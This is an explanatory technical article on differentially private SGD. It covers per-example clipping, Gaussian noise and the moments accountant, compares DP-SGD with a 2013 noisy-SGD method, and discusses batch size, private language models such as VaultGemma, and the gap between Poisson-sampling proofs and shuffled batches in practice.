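In each step of DP-SGD, the learner puts every example into the batch independently with probability q = L/n, so the batch holds L examples on average. This is Poisson sampling. The learner computes each example's gradient g separately and clips it, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate to the sum of the clipped gradients, divides by L and takes a step:

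wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ηₜ/L)(Σ clip(∇ℓ(wₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ)) + Zₜ), where Zₜ is drawn from N(0, σ²C²I).

The 2016 DP-SGD keeps the basic structure of the 2013 mini-batch update, adding one noise vector per batch and dividing by the batch size, but nearly everything else is different.

| | 2013 method | DP-SGD (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each gradient | Assumed: length at most 1 | Enforced: clipping to length C |
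| Noise | Density falls exponentially with length; mean length 2d/ε | Gaussian; mean length about σC√d |
| Batches | Disjoint | Random sample at every step |
| Passes over the data | One | Many |
| Privacy accounting | None needed across steps | Moments accountant |
| Guarantee | Pure: ε | Approximate: (ε, δ) |
| Neighbouring data sets | One record replaced | One record added or removed |
| Model | Linear classifier, convex loss | Deep network, non-convex loss |

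Abadi and colleagues cite the 2013 and 2014 papers as examples of earlier work that used noisy SGD, and add that "we make several modifications and extensions, in particular in our privacy accounting".

Clipping extends the method beyond linear classifiers by limiting the gradients of deep networks, which have no known upper limit. The learner must clip each example's gradient separately. If it clipped only the batch average, one person could still move that average by up to 2C however large the batch was, and dividing the noise by L would no longer be safe. Computing separate gradients takes longer. In the 2016 experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the time for one pass over the data rose from about 40 seconds to 180.

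C is hard to choose because if it is too small, the average of the clipped gradients may point in quite a different direction from the true gradient, while a larger C requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest using the median length of the unclipped gradients. *DP-MacAdam* (Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut, 2026) still treats the fixed threshold as a significant limitation. Its method rescales each coordinate using running averages of past noisy gradients, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee because those gradients are already protected. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.11, it reached 52.4% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for plain DP-SGD. Most of the gain seems to come from the optimiser, since a private version of Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, reached 52.0% with a fixed threshold.

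### Why did the noise have to change?

The MNIST network in the 2016 paper has 60 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and ten outputs, which gives about 70,000 weights. With a gradient bound of 1, a batch size of 600 and ε = 1, the 2013 noise would have a mean length of 140,000, or about 233 after division by 600, while the averaged gradient has length at most 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 4, the medium setting in the 2016 paper, has a mean length of about 1.8 after the same division. Part of the gap comes from the papers' different definitions of neighbouring data sets, but without that difference the 2013 noise would still have a mean length of about 117.

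The rest comes from the dimension d, since the 2013 noise grows in proportion to d and Gaussian noise in proportion to √d. Pure privacy has to hold even when the noise vector lies exactly along the direction in which one person's record shifts the gradient. In 70,000 dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the 2013 noise guards against a case that hardly ever happens. Approximate privacy lets the learner ignore such cases if their total probability is small enough.

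### How does the moments accountant work?

For a given output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability on D and its probability on D′. Pure privacy caps this number at ε. Gaussian noise allows no cap, so what matters is how rare large losses are after thousands of steps. Earlier composition theorems summarised each step by a pair (ε, δ) and combined the pairs, which discards most of what is known about the noise. The moments accountant keeps more of it, by tracking

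α(λ) = log E[exp(λ × privacy loss)]

for a range of values of λ. An upper bound on α(λ) for the whole run is the sum of the bounds for the separate steps, even though each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Markov's inequality then turns the total into a guarantee: for a chosen δ, every λ gives a valid ε = (α(λ) + log(1/δ))/λ, and the learner reports the smallest.

Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data. The main term in their proof puts the cost of a single step at about

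α(λ) ≈ ½λ(λ + 1) · q²(exp(1/σ²) − 1).

Over 10,000 steps this comes to 0.032 λ(λ + 1). The best λ, about 19, gives ε ≈ 1.25. Their full numerical calculation gives 1.26, while the best earlier composition theorem gives 9.34. At ε = 1.26, one person's record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3.5, apart from δ. At 9.34, the factor is over 11,000. Both values of ε are for the same training run, and the lower one comes from a better proof. After 400 passes, the two values of ε are 2.55 and 24.22.

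### What did DP-SGD achieve in 2016?

With δ = 10⁻⁵, the MNIST network classified 90% of test images correctly at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8. Without privacy it reached 98.3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67%, 70% and 73% at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with about 80% without privacy. For CIFAR-10, Abadi and colleagues trained the network's convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, on a separate set of photographs that they treated as public. They trained only the later layers privately.

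These values of ε are not directly comparable with the 2013 ones, because DP-SGD's bound can fail with probability δ and covers adding or removing a record rather than replacing one. Replacing a record is one removal and one addition, so the ε for a replacement can be twice as large, with a larger δ as well. DP-SGD also requires its random draws to stay secret, whereas the 2013 learner could publish which record went into which batch, as long as the assignment didn't depend on the records' contents.

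### Should batches be small or large?

Abadi and colleagues say in the 2016 paper that private training on convex problems works best with "batch sizes as small as 1". This seems to contradict the main finding of 2013, because Song and colleagues had found single records much worse than batches of five or ten on a convex problem. Both can be right because the two papers assume different ways of reading the data.

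In a single pass with disjoint batches, larger batches help because the accumulated privacy noise falls as 1/√b. With random sampling and T steps, amplification and composition together allow σ to be proportional to (b/n)√T/ε. Dividing by b and averaging over the T steps leaves noise of σ/(b√T), which is proportional to 1/(nε) because b and T cancel. Batches of one then add no more privacy noise than larger batches, and they require the least computation per step.

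Training on single records, however, takes many steps. The privacy loss from each step contains the term exp(1/σ²) − 1, which is close to 1/σ² when σ is large but grows rapidly when σ falls much below 1. At σ = 0.5, it is 54 rather than 4. At moderate ε, keeping σ near 1 with single records takes on the order of n² steps, which for MNIST is 3.6 billion, compared with the 10,000 in the example above. A learner who can't run that many steps needs larger batches. Abadi and colleagues used batches of 600 on MNIST and at least 2,000 for their reported CIFAR-10 results, where 600 had done poorly. But they attributed the need for larger batches to non-convex training being less stable.

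Dörmann, Frisk and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Noise Is Accounted Equally*, offer another explanation. Sampling error from small batches makes every step noisy, but only the added Gaussian noise counts towards the privacy guarantee. So if training can tolerate only a certain amount of noise, as much of it as possible should be Gaussian. They put 14% to 20% of the data in each batch, compared with 4% or less in earlier work, and raised σ to match. On CIFAR-10, this matched the previous best accuracy of 66.2% while lowering ε from 7.53 to 4.21. Like the earlier studies they compare themselves with, they did not count the search for good settings towards the privacy budget.

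### Language models trained with DP-SGD

Batch size matters even more for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels, plus a noiseless baseline. They found that the noise's standard deviation divided by the batch size predicts the quality of training better than σ does. The same division by b made mini-batches work in 2013. Up to a certain batch size, one non-private step on B examples does about as much as B steps on single examples, but this is no longer true once privacy noise is added.

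Privacy also changes how best to use computing power. McKenna and colleagues estimate that with 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, while the best ordinary one has about 10 billion. In private training, it is better to use the operations for larger batches. Past a certain point, extra computation barely helps. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, that point came at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights. Only more data or a weaker privacy guarantee would have helped further. They suggest that training a billion-weight model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

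*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training ran on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences in the average batch. With σ = 0.61 and a gradient bound of 1, the noise in each averaged gradient has a length of about 0.04. At the same ε and batch size, the 2013 method's noise would have an average length of about 1,900, even for a single pass over the data.

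The model is clearly weaker than an ordinary one of its size. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and the much older GPT-2.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

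The VaultGemma team say this matches the quality of non-private models from about five years earlier. In return, the model gains protection against memorising its training text. The team gave it the first 50 tokens, or word fragments, of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, exact or approximate, while every non-private Gemma model showed some. The formal guarantee applies only to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, so neither a whole document nor a person gets the full protection of ε = 2.

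Most developers can't train on this scale, so they apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune an existing model. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses private fine-tuning because private training from scratch was infeasible at the size its experiments required. Each private fine-tuning run took about 24 hours on one A100 GPU. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) privately fine-tunes a code-completion model so that it can learn a project's style without exposing the project's code. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) compares several code models and reports that private training took more time and energy, but not significantly more, at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1. Private fine-tuning protects less than private training from scratch, because it doesn't protect the text that the existing model has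 already learned from.

Better software is making private training faster. According to FCAI's *Faster AI systems that are also privacy-preserving*, a group at the University of Helsinki and collaborators at NVIDIA trained private vision models up to twice as fast as with standard libraries such as Opacus. They have not yet extended the work to large language models.

### Proofs that sample and code that shuffles

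The moments accountant assumes Poisson sampling, but Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that, for efficiency, their code shuffled the examples and cut the shuffled list into batches of equal size. They assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Under shuffling, each example appears exactly once per pass, so an example in one batch can't be in another during that pass, but the proof requires these events to be independent.

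Much of the stated privacy depends on this assumption. Without random sampling, the learner can use the rule for disjoint batches within each pass and add up the privacy losses over passes. For σ = 4 and 100 passes, the same accounting then gives an ε of about 15 instead of 1.26. Shuffling adds some privacy, so the true ε may be lower, but proving this requires a separate argument. The 2013 theorem avoids this problem because a single pass over shuffled data meets its conditions on batches.

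The mismatch has persisted. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) describes Poisson sampling as "analytically convenient but practically uncommon", and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations use shuffling instead. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) calls Poisson sampling the default of the past decade. This fits better with the other two papers if it refers to privacy calculations rather than running code.

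One remedy is to use the Poisson sampling that the proof assumes. Poisson batches vary in size, which slows down hardware built for fixed sizes. The *VaultGemma* team therefore padded batches that were too small, trimmed those that were too large, and used a privacy analysis that accounts for both changes. Padding made up less than 2% of each batch, and data loading was about as fast as usual. Other researchers are analyzing different sampling schemes instead. *Trade-off Functions* gives exact formulas for random allocation, an alternative to Poisson sampling. *Less Random, More Private* finds that a more constrained scheme can protect privacy better than Poisson sampling at realistic settings, though the two converge when the noise is very high.
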